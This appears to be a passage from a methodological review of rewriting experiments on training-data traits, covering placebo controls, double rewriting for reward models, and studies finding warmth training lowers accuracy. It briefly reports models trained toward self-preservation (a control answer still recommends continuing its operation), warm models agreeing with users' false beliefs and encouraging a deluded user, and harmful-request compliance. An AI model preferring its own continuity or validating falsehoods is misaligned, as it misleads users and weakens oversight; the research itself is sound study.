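Ordinary refinement made the solutions less useful, apparently because GPT-5.2 replaced loosely written steps with dense notation. It lowered the score by 3 points, while refinement that kept the small model's style raised it by about 1. The fair comparison is between these two GPT-5.2 arms, which differ by about 4 points. Comparing the best result, 39.12%, with 34.06% would attribute to style a difference that comes partly from changing the rewriter.

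Even the fair comparison may include some change in content, since a judge model rated the style-aligned GPT-5.2 solutions slightly less faithful to the original reasoning than the ordinary refined ones, at 4.07 against 4.26 out of 5. The training method may also have favored text in a familiar style, because it gives less weight to words to which the model assigns a low probability. With standard fine-tuning, the model's own solutions still did better than the ordinary refined ones, at 22.74% against 19.60%. But solutions that GPT-5.2 had written from scratch, which came last with the other method, did slightly better than both, at 23.26%.

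### Placebos that have an effect

A placebo edit is useful only if it has no effect, and that is hard to know in advance. De la Fuente and Conmy saw this when they trained a small Qwen model on 150 mathematics problems whose solutions ended with the final answer in a box. They then tested whether the model would also box its answers to questions on other subjects, such as gifts and technical help. It did so only 10.3% of the time. When every training solution began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate rose to 94.5%.

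To check whether stating the rule made the habit spread, the researchers replaced the rule with sentences that didn't mention boxes and left the rest of each solution identical.

| First sentence of each training solution | Non-mathematical answers in a box |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| Other filler sentences | 21.5% to 24.7% |
| "I always put my full effort into every question" | 44.5% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |
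| A statement that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |

Without a placebo, the stated rule appears to add 84 points. It adds 32 points when compared with the most effective filler and 73 when compared with the least effective. All three estimates support the view that the rule's content matters, but they vary widely in size.

De la Fuente and Conmy have no firm explanation for the effect of the fillers. They don't consider the sentence about a larger set of problems inert, because it may lead the model to treat any question as a problem with a formatted answer. Another possibility is that the model learns to begin every answer with the same fixed sentence, which then cues it to continue as it did in training, including putting the answer in a box. That could affect trait studies too, because rewriters often make text warmer by adding a stock opening. Using several placebos,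 and varying the wording within each, would show whether a result depends on one particular sentence.

A control can also fail by containing some of the treatment. In their experiments on animal welfare and self-preservation, de la Fuente and Conmy included a control called "stripped". A model rewrote the answers that gave explicit reasons, keeping their recommendations but replacing the reasons related to the trait with ordinary practical ones. When a user asked whether to kill a harmless spider or move it outside, both versions recommended moving it, the original because spiders may have experiences that matter morally and the stripped version because moving it avoids mess.

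Training on the original answers produced more concern for animals than training on the stripped ones. Both versions give reasons, so this difference reflects the kind of reason given and doesn't show whether giving reasons helps at all. The self-preservation control was weaker still. In the stripped answer to a question about whether it wanted to keep answering questions, the model no longer expressed a wish of its own, but it still warned that ending its operation would lose history and interrupt projects, and recommended continuity. When a control keeps this much of the treatment, comparing the two probably understates the treatment's full effect.

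The stripped arms had also gone through one more rewriting pass than the arms they were controls for. In the self-preservation experiment, GPT-4.1 wrote the originals and GPT-5.4-mini stripped them. Part of the difference could therefore come from the extra pass or the change of model. Removing all reasons would make a cleaner contrast in content, but it would also make the answers much shorter, so length would vary with the trait. A better control might replace each reason with an equally long passage on an unrelated point, written by the same model in the same number of passes. The researcher would still have to test whether those passages had effects of their own.

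## Can the side effects of rewriting be cancelled out?

Neutral rewrites are one way to keep a rewriter's habits, such as fixing typos, from being mistaken for an effect of the trait. Another, proposed in *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), is to rewrite the text a second time to reverse the trait and then compare the two rewrites.

The method was designed to study reward models, which are programs that score answers and help developers train assistants. A reward model might favor long answers even when the extra words add nothing, and its users would want to know how strongly. The method therefore measures effects on the score of a finished text, and applying it to a model trained on such texts requires further assumptions.

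### How double rewriting works

Let R(y) be the reward model's score for an answer y. Let Y(1) be a version of the answer that has the trait and Y(0) a version that lacks it but is otherwise identical. W is 1 if the original answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. Reber and colleagues define three effects:

effect on all texts = E[R(Y(1)) − R(Y(0))]

effect on texts that have the trait = E[R(Y(1)) − R(Y(0)) | W = 1]

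effect on texts that lack the trait = E[R(Y(1)) − R(Y(0)) | W = 0]

The last two can differ because people may write warmly about grief or illness and plainly about recipes. For example, if a quarter of the texts are warm, and warmth adds 2 points to their scores but would add 6 to the scores of the rest, the average effect across all texts is 5 points.

Nobody can observe both versions of an answer, so the method estimates them. Write Re(y, w) for the rewriter's attempt to give y the trait (w = 1) or remove it (w = 0). Each text contributes one difference:

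if the original has the trait: R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

if the original lacks the trait: R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

Averaging the first kind of difference estimates the trait's effect on texts that have it, and averaging the second kind estimates the effect on texts that lack it. The average over all texts estimates the overall effect. None of these formulas uses a score for the original text.

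In the paper's typo example, the original has the trait and scores −7.6. The rewriter removes the trait but also corrects the typos, and the score rises to −5.6. When the rewriter restores the trait, the typos stay corrected and the score stays at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which makes the trait look harmful, while comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of 0.

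One of the paper's samples, a film review, shows such a sequence. The trait is whether the text begins with a vowel, which should hardly matter to anyone.

| Version | Begins with a vowel | Opening words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | "Imagine that you aer asked by yoru date" | 0.064 |
| Rewrite | No | "Picture being asked by your date" | 0.096 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | "Imagine being asked by your date" | 0.095 |

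The single comparison gives −0.032 and the double one −0.001. Three of the ten printed reviews begin with a vowel, and all three contain typos. For these, the single comparisons average −0.021 and the double ones are almost exactly zero. In two of the three, the rewriter failed to change the trait. For example, it turned "Up until" into "Until". The double comparison would have been near zero for those two regardless of how an initial vowel affects the reward model's score, so researchers have to check that each pass changed the trait.

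### How well it works on reward models

Reber and colleagues ran two semi-synthetic tests, using real texts with an artificial correlation between two traits. The first used about 9,000 film reviews and a program that scores how positive a review is. Length should have almost no effect on that score. By choosing which reviews to include, the researchers raised the share of positive reviews that were long from 50% to 100%, and lowered the same share among negative reviews to match. As the correlation grew, the apparent effect of length also grew when they simply compared the scores of long and short reviews, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

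The second test used 5,148 answers that people had rated for helpfulness and complexity. As the researchers made the helpful answers more complex, the estimated effect of helpfulness on a reward model called ArmoRM grew in the simple comparison but stayed roughly constant with double rewrites. Nobody knows the true effect, so the constant estimate could still be off by a fixed amount. Estimates from single rewrites were nearly as stable, so this test is better evidence for rewriting in general than for the second rewrite.

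The second pass made more difference to estimates of how much ArmoRM rewards length when Reber and colleagues studied answers from a Reddit forum. In the paper's eight randomly chosen examples, lengthening the four short answers appears to add 0.029 to the score by the single comparison but only 0.004 by the double one. For the four long answers, the figures are 0.009 and about zero. Forum posts are untidy, so a rewrite that makes one longer also makes it neater, and the single comparison's estimate for length includes the effect of neatness.

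In a comparison of three reward models, estimates based on existing answers also overstated the length bias of one model, FsfairX. A successor built to remove that bias did so, but began to penalize complexity.

The method is cheap at this scale. Both passes over 25,000 film reviews cost about $60.

### The two assumptions

The proof that side effects cancel splits the score into two parts:

R = f(w, z) + g(ξ)

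Here w is the trait, z is everything the rewriter leaves alone, such as the topic, and ξ is everything it might change by accident, such as spelling. The first assumption is that every rewrite draws ξ from the same distribution, whether the rewriter is adding the trait or removing it and whatever text it starts from. The second is that f and g simply add up, so a side effect changes the score by the same amount with or without the trait. The expected difference between the two rewrites is then

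[f(1, z) + average g] − [f(0, z) + average g] = f(1, z) − f(0, z)

which is the effect of the trait.

The first assumption fails if the side effects depend on the starting text. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) examines 15,705 pieces of advice that a model had rewritten in a different register after being told to preserve the verdict, stance and depth. Only 36.5% kept their persona, and the median length rose from 51 words to 116. Gloomy "Doomer" advice became "Healer" advice in 34% of cases and "Stoic" advice in 25%, while Stoic advice became Healer advice in 38%. A second pass would start from different personas than the first did, and would probably change them in different proportions.

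The quality of a rewrite also depends on whether it adds or removes an attribute. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), a judge model rated ordinary prompted rewrites 9.38 out of 10 for quality when they added an attribute but 7.97 when they removed one. With a more elaborate rewriting method, the scores were 9.60 and 9.32, so the side effects may come closer to cancelling out with a better rewriter.

A second rewriting pass changes a text differently from the first, even when the instructions are identical. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase texts 15 times in a row. After the first pass, the models mostly swapped synonyms, and they soon began alternating between two similar versions. *ARB* (2026) found a normalized edit distance of 0.602 when models rewrote human text and 0.348 when they rewrote their own.

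If the first pass's side effects persist, as corrected spelling does, a lighter second pass does no harm. Side effects that build up with each pass are a bigger problem. Belem and colleagues' radiology sentences became more certain with repeated paraphrasing, so text rewritten twice may sound more certain than the text it is compared with.

The second assumption, additivity, fails when a side effect changes how much the trait matters. Suppose a reward model adds 2 points for warmth in casual text but only 0.5 in formal text, and the rewriter makes everything formal. The side effects balance because both rewrites are equally formal, but the double comparison gives 0.5 points for warmth when the correct value for the casual originals is 2.

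### Applying the method to training data

To use double rewriting in a training study, a researcher with a corpus of plain answers could have a model make each answer warm, and then have it make each warm answer plain again. One arm would train on the warm rewrites and the other on the rewrites of those rewrites:

effect = E[B(M(warm rewrites))] − E[B(M(warm rewrites made plain again))]

B is again the measured behavior and M is the trained model. If the source texts were warm, the order would reverse, and the rewrites of rewrites would form the warm arm. This design extrapolates from the work of Reber and colleagues, who scored finished texts. Neither their proof nor their tests cover a model trained on those texts.

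One advantage of this design over a neutral rewrite is that it can keep claims added by the warm rewrite in both arms. The warm rice answer from earlier, for example, added that freezing rice saves cooking. A neutral rewrite would lack that claim, so the arms would differ in content as well as warmth. A rewriter told only to remove the warmth from the warm answer might keep the claim as "This also saves cooking".

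The drawback is that one arm has gone through the rewriter once and the other twice. A researcher could even this out by paraphrasing each plain answer neutrally before making it warm, so that both arms have had two passes. Making two opposite rewrites directly from each original needs fewer passes. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) does this with scientific manuscripts, comparing positive and negative versions of each paper made by the same rewriter. Both versions have had one pass, but as with any opposite-trait comparison, the researcher can't tell which of the two traits caused the difference.

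If half the source texts are warm and half are plain, rewriting each text once may be enough. The warm arm would contain the warm originals and warm rewrites of the plain ones, and the plain arm would contain the plain originals and plain rewrites of the warm ones. Half of each arm would be rewritten text, so the rewriter's habits would roughly balance, but they would affect different texts in each arm. If most of the warm originals were about health, for example, those health answers would be rewritten only in the plain arm.

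#### Why additivity is harder to defend

A reward model scores each text separately, so a misspelling in one answer can't affect the score of another. But a language model trained on the texts learns from the whole corpus. A side effect that appears in a few answers may not change the model's behavior, but if it appears in thousands, the model may learn to reproduce it, and may learn it together with the trait as a single style.

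Suppose that rewriting makes claims more confident, and that a researcher has trained four models to separate confidence from warmth:

| Training text | Plain | Warm | Effect of warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original level of confidence | 74% correct | 72% correct | −2 points |
| Raised confidence | 73% correct | 66% correct | −7 points |

If both rewritten arms have raised confidence, double rewriting gives a loss of seven points. That is correct for confident text, but the loss is only two points for text with the original level of confidence. The difference between the two effects, −7 − (−2) = −5, is the interaction, which must be zero for the effects to be additive. The problem can be detected only with the two arms that have the original level of confidence, and producing them requires a rewriter or editor that can change warmth without changing confidence.

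Random side effects largely cancel when a researcher averages the 9,000 differences from scoring 9,000 reviews, but training two models on those same reviews gives only one difference. To estimate its uncertainty, the researcher has to repeat the training with new seeds, and preferably the rewriting too, because new seeds alone would leave every model in an arm trained on the same accidental wording.

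#### Why lost content doesn't come back

In the second pass, the rewriter's only input is the first rewrite. If the first pass removed the word "sealed" from the advice about freezing rice, nothing in that input shows what kind of container the original recommended, so the rewriter can only leave the detail out or guess.

One of Reber and colleagues' samples shows how badly this can distort an estimate. The original is a helpful summary of a conversation about treatments for anxiety, and it scores 0.164. When asked to make it less helpful, the rewriter produced "There are pills and talking", which scores 0.047. When asked to make that more helpful, it offered to help and asked for more details about the pills, which scores 0.040. The single comparison puts the effect of helpfulness at 0.117, but the double comparison puts it at −0.007, because the supposedly helpful version no longer contains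 anything helpful.

If both rewrites lack the same detail, its absence can't by itself create a difference between them. But the experiment then measures the trait's effect on less detailed text, and guesses made in the second pass appear in only one arm. The losses are easier to see in longer chains of rewrites. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) describes small changes of meaning and fact that accumulate as models reprocess text. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people found text more polished and credible after 100 passes between models, although its facts had degraded. Two passes should do much less damage, but polish is still poor evidence of accuracy.

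*Multi-Attribute Constraint Satisfaction via Language Model Rewriting* (2024) suggests showing the rewriter the original text at every step to reduce content drift. In a double-rewrite design, this could undo the correction, because the rewriter might copy the original's wording, including the quirks that the first pass removed. The comparison would then resemble a single rewrite. Giving the rewriter a list of the original's facts and qualifications instead would restore the content with less risk of restoring the style.

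### Adjusting for length after training

Some researchers try to correct for side effects when they analyze the results, instead of removing them from the text. For example, the warmth study in the next section adjusts for the length of the trained models' answers. Such an adjustment generally tests whether a warm model still makes more errors than a plain one when their answers are equally long.

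Adjusting for answer length can hide part of the effect of training, because training may have caused the difference in length. Suppose that, for both models, 30% of long answers and 20% of short ones contain an error. If the warm model writes long answers 80% of the time and the plain model 20% of the time, their error rates are 28% and 22%. Adjusting for length reduces this six-point difference to zero, but training on the warm text would still produce a model with an error rate six points higher. The adjusted figure shows whether warm training affects accuracy other than through longer answers, not how much it affects accuracy overall.

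Matching answers by length can also mean comparing answers to different questions. A plain model might give long answers only to hard questions, while a warm model gives them to every question. Among the long answers, the warm model's would be to easier questions on average, so the matching could hide real harm. Testing both models on the same questions doesn't fix this if the analysis groups the answers by length.

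If the concern is that the warm training text was longer, the placebo arm described earlier addresses it directly by adding text that isn't warm. The length of the trained model's answers is the wrong thing to adjust. Shortening the warm text to remove the difference is riskier than using a placebo. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that when developers correct a reward model for length alone, training shifts toward features that correlate with length, especially flattery and expressed confidence. It also cites a case in which two methods of removing length bias, one of which balanced the data, made a reward model worse at predicting people's preferences. Failures more than doubled on questions where people preferred the longer answer, presumably because some of the extra length had been useful.

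### Dropping the pairs that drifted

Another correction is to delete every pair whose content changed. Even if every arm loses the same items, the filter changes which rewrites the experiment tests.

Larger rewrites are more likely to alter the content, so filtering out the failures can weaken the trait being tested. *VWEN* (2026), which trains a model to paraphrase Vietnamese, found that unfiltered pairs with very different wording were often not paraphrases. Suppose that half of 1,000 warm rewrites are mild and half are strong, and that content drifts in 5% of the mild ones and 40% of the strong ones. A perfect filter leaves 475 mild and 300 strong rewrites, so the strong share falls from 50% to 39% and the experiment tests less warmth on average. A real filter does worse because, as Kaliutau found, judge models overlook more errors in heavily reworded passages, so the remaining strong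 rewrites will contain more of the undetected errors.

Which examples remain after filtering can matter as much as how many. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) rewrote training answers for four open models and found that rewriting the answers an influence method ranked highest changed the models' behavior more than rewriting answers chosen in other ways. If a filter removed examples like these, the trait would seem to have little effect. Reporting the topic, length and trait strength of both the dropped and the remaining pairs would at least show what kind of text the result applies to.

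The researcher could also keep the failed items by using their source text. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) does this when preparing fine-tuning data, so that no example is lost. In a trait study, both arms would need to use the source text for the same items. If a fifth of the items did so and the effect were proportional to the amount of rewritten text, a five-point effect would appear as four. Unlike the bias from dropping pairs, that loss is predictable, but only if the effect is proportional, which training doesn't guarantee. If only the warm arm used source text, it would contain more human writing than the other arm, and the rewriter's habits would again be more common in one arm than the other.

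### Putting bounds on what nobody measured

When a side effect can't be removed, a researcher can ask how large it would have to be to change the conclusion. For rewrites that help to find the biases of judge models, *VoirDire* (2026) shows that the error in the estimated pattern of bias is at most 2ρ/λ, where ρ is an upper bound on the total size of the unwanted changes and noise, and λ is the strength of the intended signal. If ρ is a tenth of λ, the error is at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewrites therefore don't have to be perfect, as long as their faults are small compared with the intended change.

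Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, developed a more general bound for studies of how readers respond to text. They want the effect of one attribute with the rest of the text held fixed, but no list of measurements captures everything else in a text. Their estimate therefore leaves something out, and they limit the resulting error:

|estimate − true effect| ≤ σ × ν × C(Y) × C(D)

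The first term, σ, is the typical error when a model predicts readers' responses from the attribute and the measured features. The second, ν, grows when some kinds of text almost always or almost never have the attribute, which leaves few fair comparisons. The researcher chooses the last two terms, C(Y) and C(D), which describe how much the unmeasured features would help to predict the response and the attribute, respectively.

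Suppose that profanity lowers readers' ratings by an estimated 0.30, with σ = 1 and ν = 2. If both C terms are 0.3, the error is at most 0.18, so the true effect lies between −0.48 and −0.12. If both are 0.4, the error could be as large as 0.32, so the true effect could be zero. Lin and colleagues define the robustness value as the size of the estimate divided by σν, which is 0.15 here. The true effect has the same sign as the estimate as long as the product of the two C terms is below this value.

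Measuring more features reduces σ but can increase ν. A detailed embedding might capture the trait itself, so that hardly any text with profanity resembles a text without it. Paired rewrites help limit ν because every source text appears once with the trait and once without it. If rewriting doesn't change the measured features, such as topic, each version is equally likely and ν takes its lowest possible value, 2. Adding a feature that the rewriter changes, such as length, increases ν.

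To choose realistic C terms, Lin and colleagues left out features they knew to be relevant and measured how much predictive power was lost. They tried this on Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, where a clinical trial supplied the true difference between the drugs. Omitting word categories such as exercise or healing, or even masking the drug names and body weights, did not move the bound past zero. But the data were noisy enough that the ordinary confidence interval already included zero, which shows that a result can be safe from unmeasured differences and still be too uncertain to use.

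The formula doesn't carry over directly to training studies, because it needs many texts, each with its own response, and a training study has only a handful of models, each trained on a whole corpus. But researchers can still calibrate against a known change. Suppose the warm rewrites make 10% of sentences more certain than the neutral rewrites do, and the warm model is four points less accurate than the neutral one. The researcher could take the neutral rewrites, make 30% of the sentences more certain, and train another model. If that model is three points less accurate than the neutral one, added certainty might explain about one of the four points. This assumes that the loss is proportional to the number of altered sentences, which the researcher could test by training one more model with 10% altered.

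## Does training on warmer answers make a model less accurate?

Ibrahim and colleagues concluded that training on warmer answers does make a model less accurate. They fine-tuned five models on their 3,667 warm answers: GPT-4o (which had written the answers), Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, and Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The models became much warmer over the first two passes through the data and changed little after that, so the researchers tested them after the second pass.

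The researchers measured warmth with a score based on whether a text is more likely to follow words like "My friend said" than "The stranger said". This score is a doubtful guide to empathy, since Shi and colleagues found that it picked the more empathetic of two answers only 31% of the time, worse than guessing. But human raters also found the fine-tuned models warmer than the originals, so the training does seem to have changed the trait.

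### What the tests found

The researchers asked each model questions with known answers before and after the warmth training, and GPT-4o graded the replies. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the question set.

| Question set | What it covers | Rise in errors after warmth training |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical exam questions, reworded to be about a relative | 8.6 points |
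| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 points |

The average rise was 7.43 points after allowing for differences between models and question sets. In a summary for general readers, Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a question about whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models answer that this is a hoax, but a warm one might answer that it's "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

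The researchers then added a sentence about the user to each question. The accuracy gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference.

In another version, the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." With these prompts, the warm models made 11 points more errors than the originals. Across all the contexts, they made 7.6 points more errors even when the user suggested nothing, so extra deference to the user accounts for only about 3.4 points of the gap.

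### Why the abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points

An average rise of 7.43 points in errors seems to conflict with the abstract of the 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, which reports a rise of 10 to 30 points. The paper's detailed results explain the difference. Each figure below is the rise in errors averaged over the four question sets.

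| Model | Plain question | False belief | Sad user | Sad user with false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 13.2 | 20.8 | 27.5 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 13.4 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
| Llama 70B | 4.8 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama 8B | 0.2 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 6.9 |

The full results cover 18 versions of the questions for each model. The rise exceeds 10 points in only about a third of these cases, nearly all involving Mistral-Small or Qwen-32B. On plain questions, only Mistral-Small's rise exceeds 10 points. The abstract's range therefore describes the worse cases, and 7.43 points is the better figure for a typical question.

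The average effect of sadness also doesn't hold for every model. Sadness widened the gap a great deal for Qwen and both Llama models, but the gap narrowed for Mistral-Small and GPT-4o.

### Could something other than warmth explain the errors?

Ibrahim and colleagues ran four further analyses to rule out other causes. In the first, they tested the models on broad knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and refusal of harmful requests (AdvBench). Most scores barely changed. The main exception was Llama 8B, which fell from 63.8% to 55.2% on MMLU, even though its accuracy on the plain questions above had barely dropped. Warmth training evidently did not erase the models' knowledge. But fine-tuning on any set of chat answers might make a model less accurate in conversation without lowering its benchmark scores, so this test can't show that warmth was responsible.

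The grading might also explain part of the gap. The judge had instructions to accept a reply if any part of it matched the correct answer, so a reply that lists three possible diagnoses has a better chance than one that lists only one. A warm model may list fewer if it uses much of its reply to express sympathy. The judge agreed with one human grader 90% of the time and with another 86%, but those rates combine warm and original replies, so they don't show whether it graded both kinds alike.

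Refusals raise a similar problem, because the researchers left them out of the results for every set except Disinfo. The original Llama 70B declined 633 of 14,000 medical prompts and the warm version only 50. Wrong answers to the additional questions the warm version attempted could explain up to about four points of its loss on MedQA. Refusals can't explain the losses of Qwen and Mistral-Small, which rarely refused before or after training.

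In the second analysis, the researchers adjusted for reply length, because the warm models' replies were shorter (734 characters on average, against 877 for the original models) and longer replies were slightly more accurate. After the adjustment, 6.99 points of the 7.43-point difference remained, so length explains very little of it.

#### Training on cold answers

The third and most informative control was to fine-tune Qwen-32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on cold answers, which were direct, concise and unemotional. After this training, the models' error rates changed by anywhere from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the comparisons.

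According to the preprint, GPT-4o produced the cold answers by removing the warmth from the warm ones. As with double rewriting, a fact lost in the first pass is probably missing from both versions, so lost facts are unlikely to explain the gap.

Cold answers are not a neutral baseline. The instruction for writing them asked for efficient, clear and information-focused text, and Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the warm and cold styles may differ in more than warmth. On plain questions, cold training raised Llama 70B's accuracy by 7.1 points, while warm training lowered it by 4.8. More than half of the 11.9-point gap between the warm and cold versions could therefore come from a benefit of cold text.

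Qwen provides better evidence that warmth itself lowers accuracy. Cold training changed its accuracy by less than 1.5 points in every context, while warm training with the same settings and conversations lowered its accuracy on plain questions by 9.7 points. Training on the conversations may still have reduced accuracy somewhat, with the directness of the cold answers offsetting the loss.

The GPT-4o comparison is weaker because the warm and cold versions used different training settings. The researchers set the learning-rate multiplier, which controls how far each update moves the model, to 0.25 for the warm version and 0.1 for the cold one, because cold training was unstable at higher values. The cold model may have stayed closer to the original partly because of this lower learning rate.

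Subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation for the main result. GPT-4o wrote all the training text, yet the models that lost the most accuracy on plain questions were Qwen and Mistral-Small, which don't share a base model with GPT-4o.

#### Asking for warmth without training

In the fourth analysis, the researchers used a system prompt to tell the models to be warm, instead of training them. They report smaller and less consistent losses in accuracy than after fine-tuning. In the preprint's figures, for example, Qwen became less accurate in all 18 versions of the test, by 4.1 points on plain questions and by up to 11.8 when the user stated a false belief. Llama 70B became more accurate in 15 of the 18, including a gain of 4.4 points on plain questions.

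### The missing comparison

All of these results would be easier to interpret alongside results from models trained on the original answers, but neither the article nor the preprint's appendices describe any such models. Shi and colleagues added this comparison in October 2026, using their larger version of the dataset and three models with about eight billion parameters each. The table gives average accuracy on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA, the three question sets that both teams used in a similar form.

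| Model | No further training | Unrewritten answers | Warm answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 66.3% | 62.0% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3 | 67.3% | 61.7% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.3% | 54.3% | 58.0% |
| Average | 65.7% | 59.3% | 59.8% |

Compared with the untrained models, the warm ones lost 5.9 points, close to the original finding. But the models trained on unrewritten answers lost 6.4 points, so the loss also occurs without warmth. Someone who had only the first and last columns would attribute it to warmth.

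This is strong evidence that the untrained model is the wrong baseline, but it doesn't show that warmth was harmless in the original study. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues did for their open models, and twice the learning rate, so their training itself may have done more damage. The results for the original study's cold Qwen model suggest that lighter training on these conversations need not do much harm.

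The unrewritten answers also came from an older version of ChatGPT, while GPT-4o had rewritten the warm ones. If GPT-4o improved the answers in other ways, those improvements could have hidden a loss of accuracy caused by warmth. Comparing the warm answers with neutral rewrites by GPT-4o would have avoided this problem.

Shi and colleagues' testing method may also have hidden part of the effect. On ten of their eleven tests, the untrained Llama's scores match those it got with a system prompt that forbids emotional language. Shi and colleagues probably gave the trained models the same prompt, which could have reduced their warmth, although these models still scored much higher for empathy than the models trained on unrewritten answers.

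Their measure of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right, can't show whether warmth increases it. The untrained Llama already sided with the user 96% of the time, leaving almost no room for an increase.

### Adding only emojis or compliments

An informal replication also included a model trained on unrewritten answers. Its author took 2,500 opening questions from the same collection of conversations and had GPT-4o write new answers. The author added 250 refusals of harmful requests, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's ability to refuse. The author then trained one copy of GPT-4o on these answers as they were and others on warm or cold rewrites. For two further versions, the author kept the original wording and added either emojis or, where the subject allowed it, an opening compliment.

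In the test, which was more extreme than a factual quiz, the model Grok 3 played a user who became increasingly deluded over ten steps, and a judge model scored how far each GPT-4o model pushed back or played along. The warm model did noticeably worse than the one trained on unrewritten answers, and the cold one did better. The compliment model seemed slightly worse, and the emoji model scored worse by less than the margin of error. A second judge and a second benchmark gave broadly similar results.

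The replication supports the view that warm text has an effect beyond that of fine-tuning, at least on this behavior, but it used only nine conversation scripts. The author ran each one 15 times for the first set of results, which reduces random variation but doesn't show whether the finding would hold for other scripts. After reading some of the transcripts, the author thought the models were more alike than different. For example, both the warm model and the one trained on unrewritten answers encouraged a user who described following whispers and performing rituals under the full moon.

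The author also had trouble reproducing the original result on factual questions. When the user suggested a wrong answer, about as many of the model's replies improved as got worse. Some of the TruthfulQA questions seemed badly suited to this test. For example, when the question was what happens if you open an umbrella indoors, the grader could reject a reply that some people consider it bad luck, because the expected answer was that you might knock something over. The author had no access to the original code or data, so a difference in method may explain the failure.

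### Warm answers that calm instead of agreeing

Cheung and Yang tested whether a different kind of warmth would do less harm. They measured how often models complied with harmful requests, so their results don't directly show how warmth affects accuracy. They made three training sets from the same conversations. The first used the original warmth instruction. For the second, GPT-4o made the users' messages blunt and skeptical but left the answers alone. For the third, it also made the answers warm and de-escalating, meaning calm and polite without giving in to the user.

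The table shows how often each model failed to refuse 300 harmful requests.

| Training data | SmolLM3 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 95.7% | 40.3% | 60.7% |
| Generic warm answers | 51.7% | 56.3% | 49.0% | 36.0% |
| Blunt users, original answers | 18.0% | 22.3% | 35.7% | 32.3% |
| Blunt users, de-escalating answers | 42.3% | 27.7% | 41.3% | 26.7% |

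On the first set of attacks, all four models complied less often after training on de-escalating answers than after training on generic warm ones. On a second set of 265 attacks, three of the four complied less often. Only three of these eight differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In a test with mental-health conversations, the de-escalating version of every model did better on both measures.

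The comparison doesn't isolate the kind of warmth, because the users' messages changed too. The last two rows of the table are a better match because they have the same blunt users and differ only in the answers. Making the answers warm and de-escalating raised compliance by 24 points for SmolLM3, 5 for Llama and 6 for Qwen, and lowered it by 6 for Mistral. On the second set of attacks, the average difference was close to zero. The benefit over generic warmth may therefore come largely from the blunt users, and even calm warmth may make some models more compliant.

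A program counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so a change in style could also alter the score without changing which requests the model would comply with. In one example, the de-escalating model responded to a request for torture methods by apologizing, claiming not to understand, and offering to help if the user explained further. That response is safer than giving instructions, but it isn't a clear refusal.

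### Warmth or validation?

The original instruction called for validation as well as a friendly, informal style, and a model that learns to validate people's feelings might also learn to agree with their mistakes.

Validation plausibly explains the additional errors when a user is sad or states a false belief, because the message then contains a feeling or belief to validate. The warm models also did worse on plain questions, such as trivia, which validation explains less well because those questions express no feeling or opinion. If warmth caused those errors, a friendly style or less careful answering in general may have contributed.

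The system prompts that Shi and colleagues tested give some evidence about the two parts. The extreme-empathy prompt, the warmest of the four described earlier, called for validation in every response. Another used the original study's wording, which also called for validation but added the informal style of a close friend. A third allowed brief sympathy but forbade agreement with incorrect claims. Empathy scores run from 1 to 5.

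| System prompt | GPT-4o-mini: empathy | GPT-4o-mini: MedQA | Llama 8B: empathy | Llama 8B: MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal, no emotional language | 3.67 | 75.6% | 3.47 | 55.0% |
| Extreme empathy | 4.73 | 74.4% | 4.69 | 51.6% |
| Close friend (original study) | 4.34 | 73.2% | 4.67 | 42.6% |
| Sympathy without false agreement | 3.79 | 76.6% | 3.77 | 61.4% |

The close-friend prompt made Llama no more empathetic than the extreme prompt did, but it lowered the model's MedQA score by nine more points. Both prompts ask for validation, so the informal style may have caused some of the loss. Some may also have come from failures to keep to the test's multiple-choice format. Cheung and Yang avoided multiple-choice tests because they thought warmth training makes models worse at following that format. The last prompt caused no loss, but it also required accuracy and added little warmth, so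 it can't show that strong warmth without validation is safe.

A second training experiment by Shi and colleagues points more toward validation as the cause of lower accuracy. GPT-4o answered 4,803 prompts similar to those in the tests, each in two styles. One set of answers used the close-friend style throughout, and the other used a tone suited to each subject, which was firm for prompts about sycophancy. Models trained on the warm answers had accuracy within three points of the untrained models on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA, and did slightly better on average than those trained on the varied tones.

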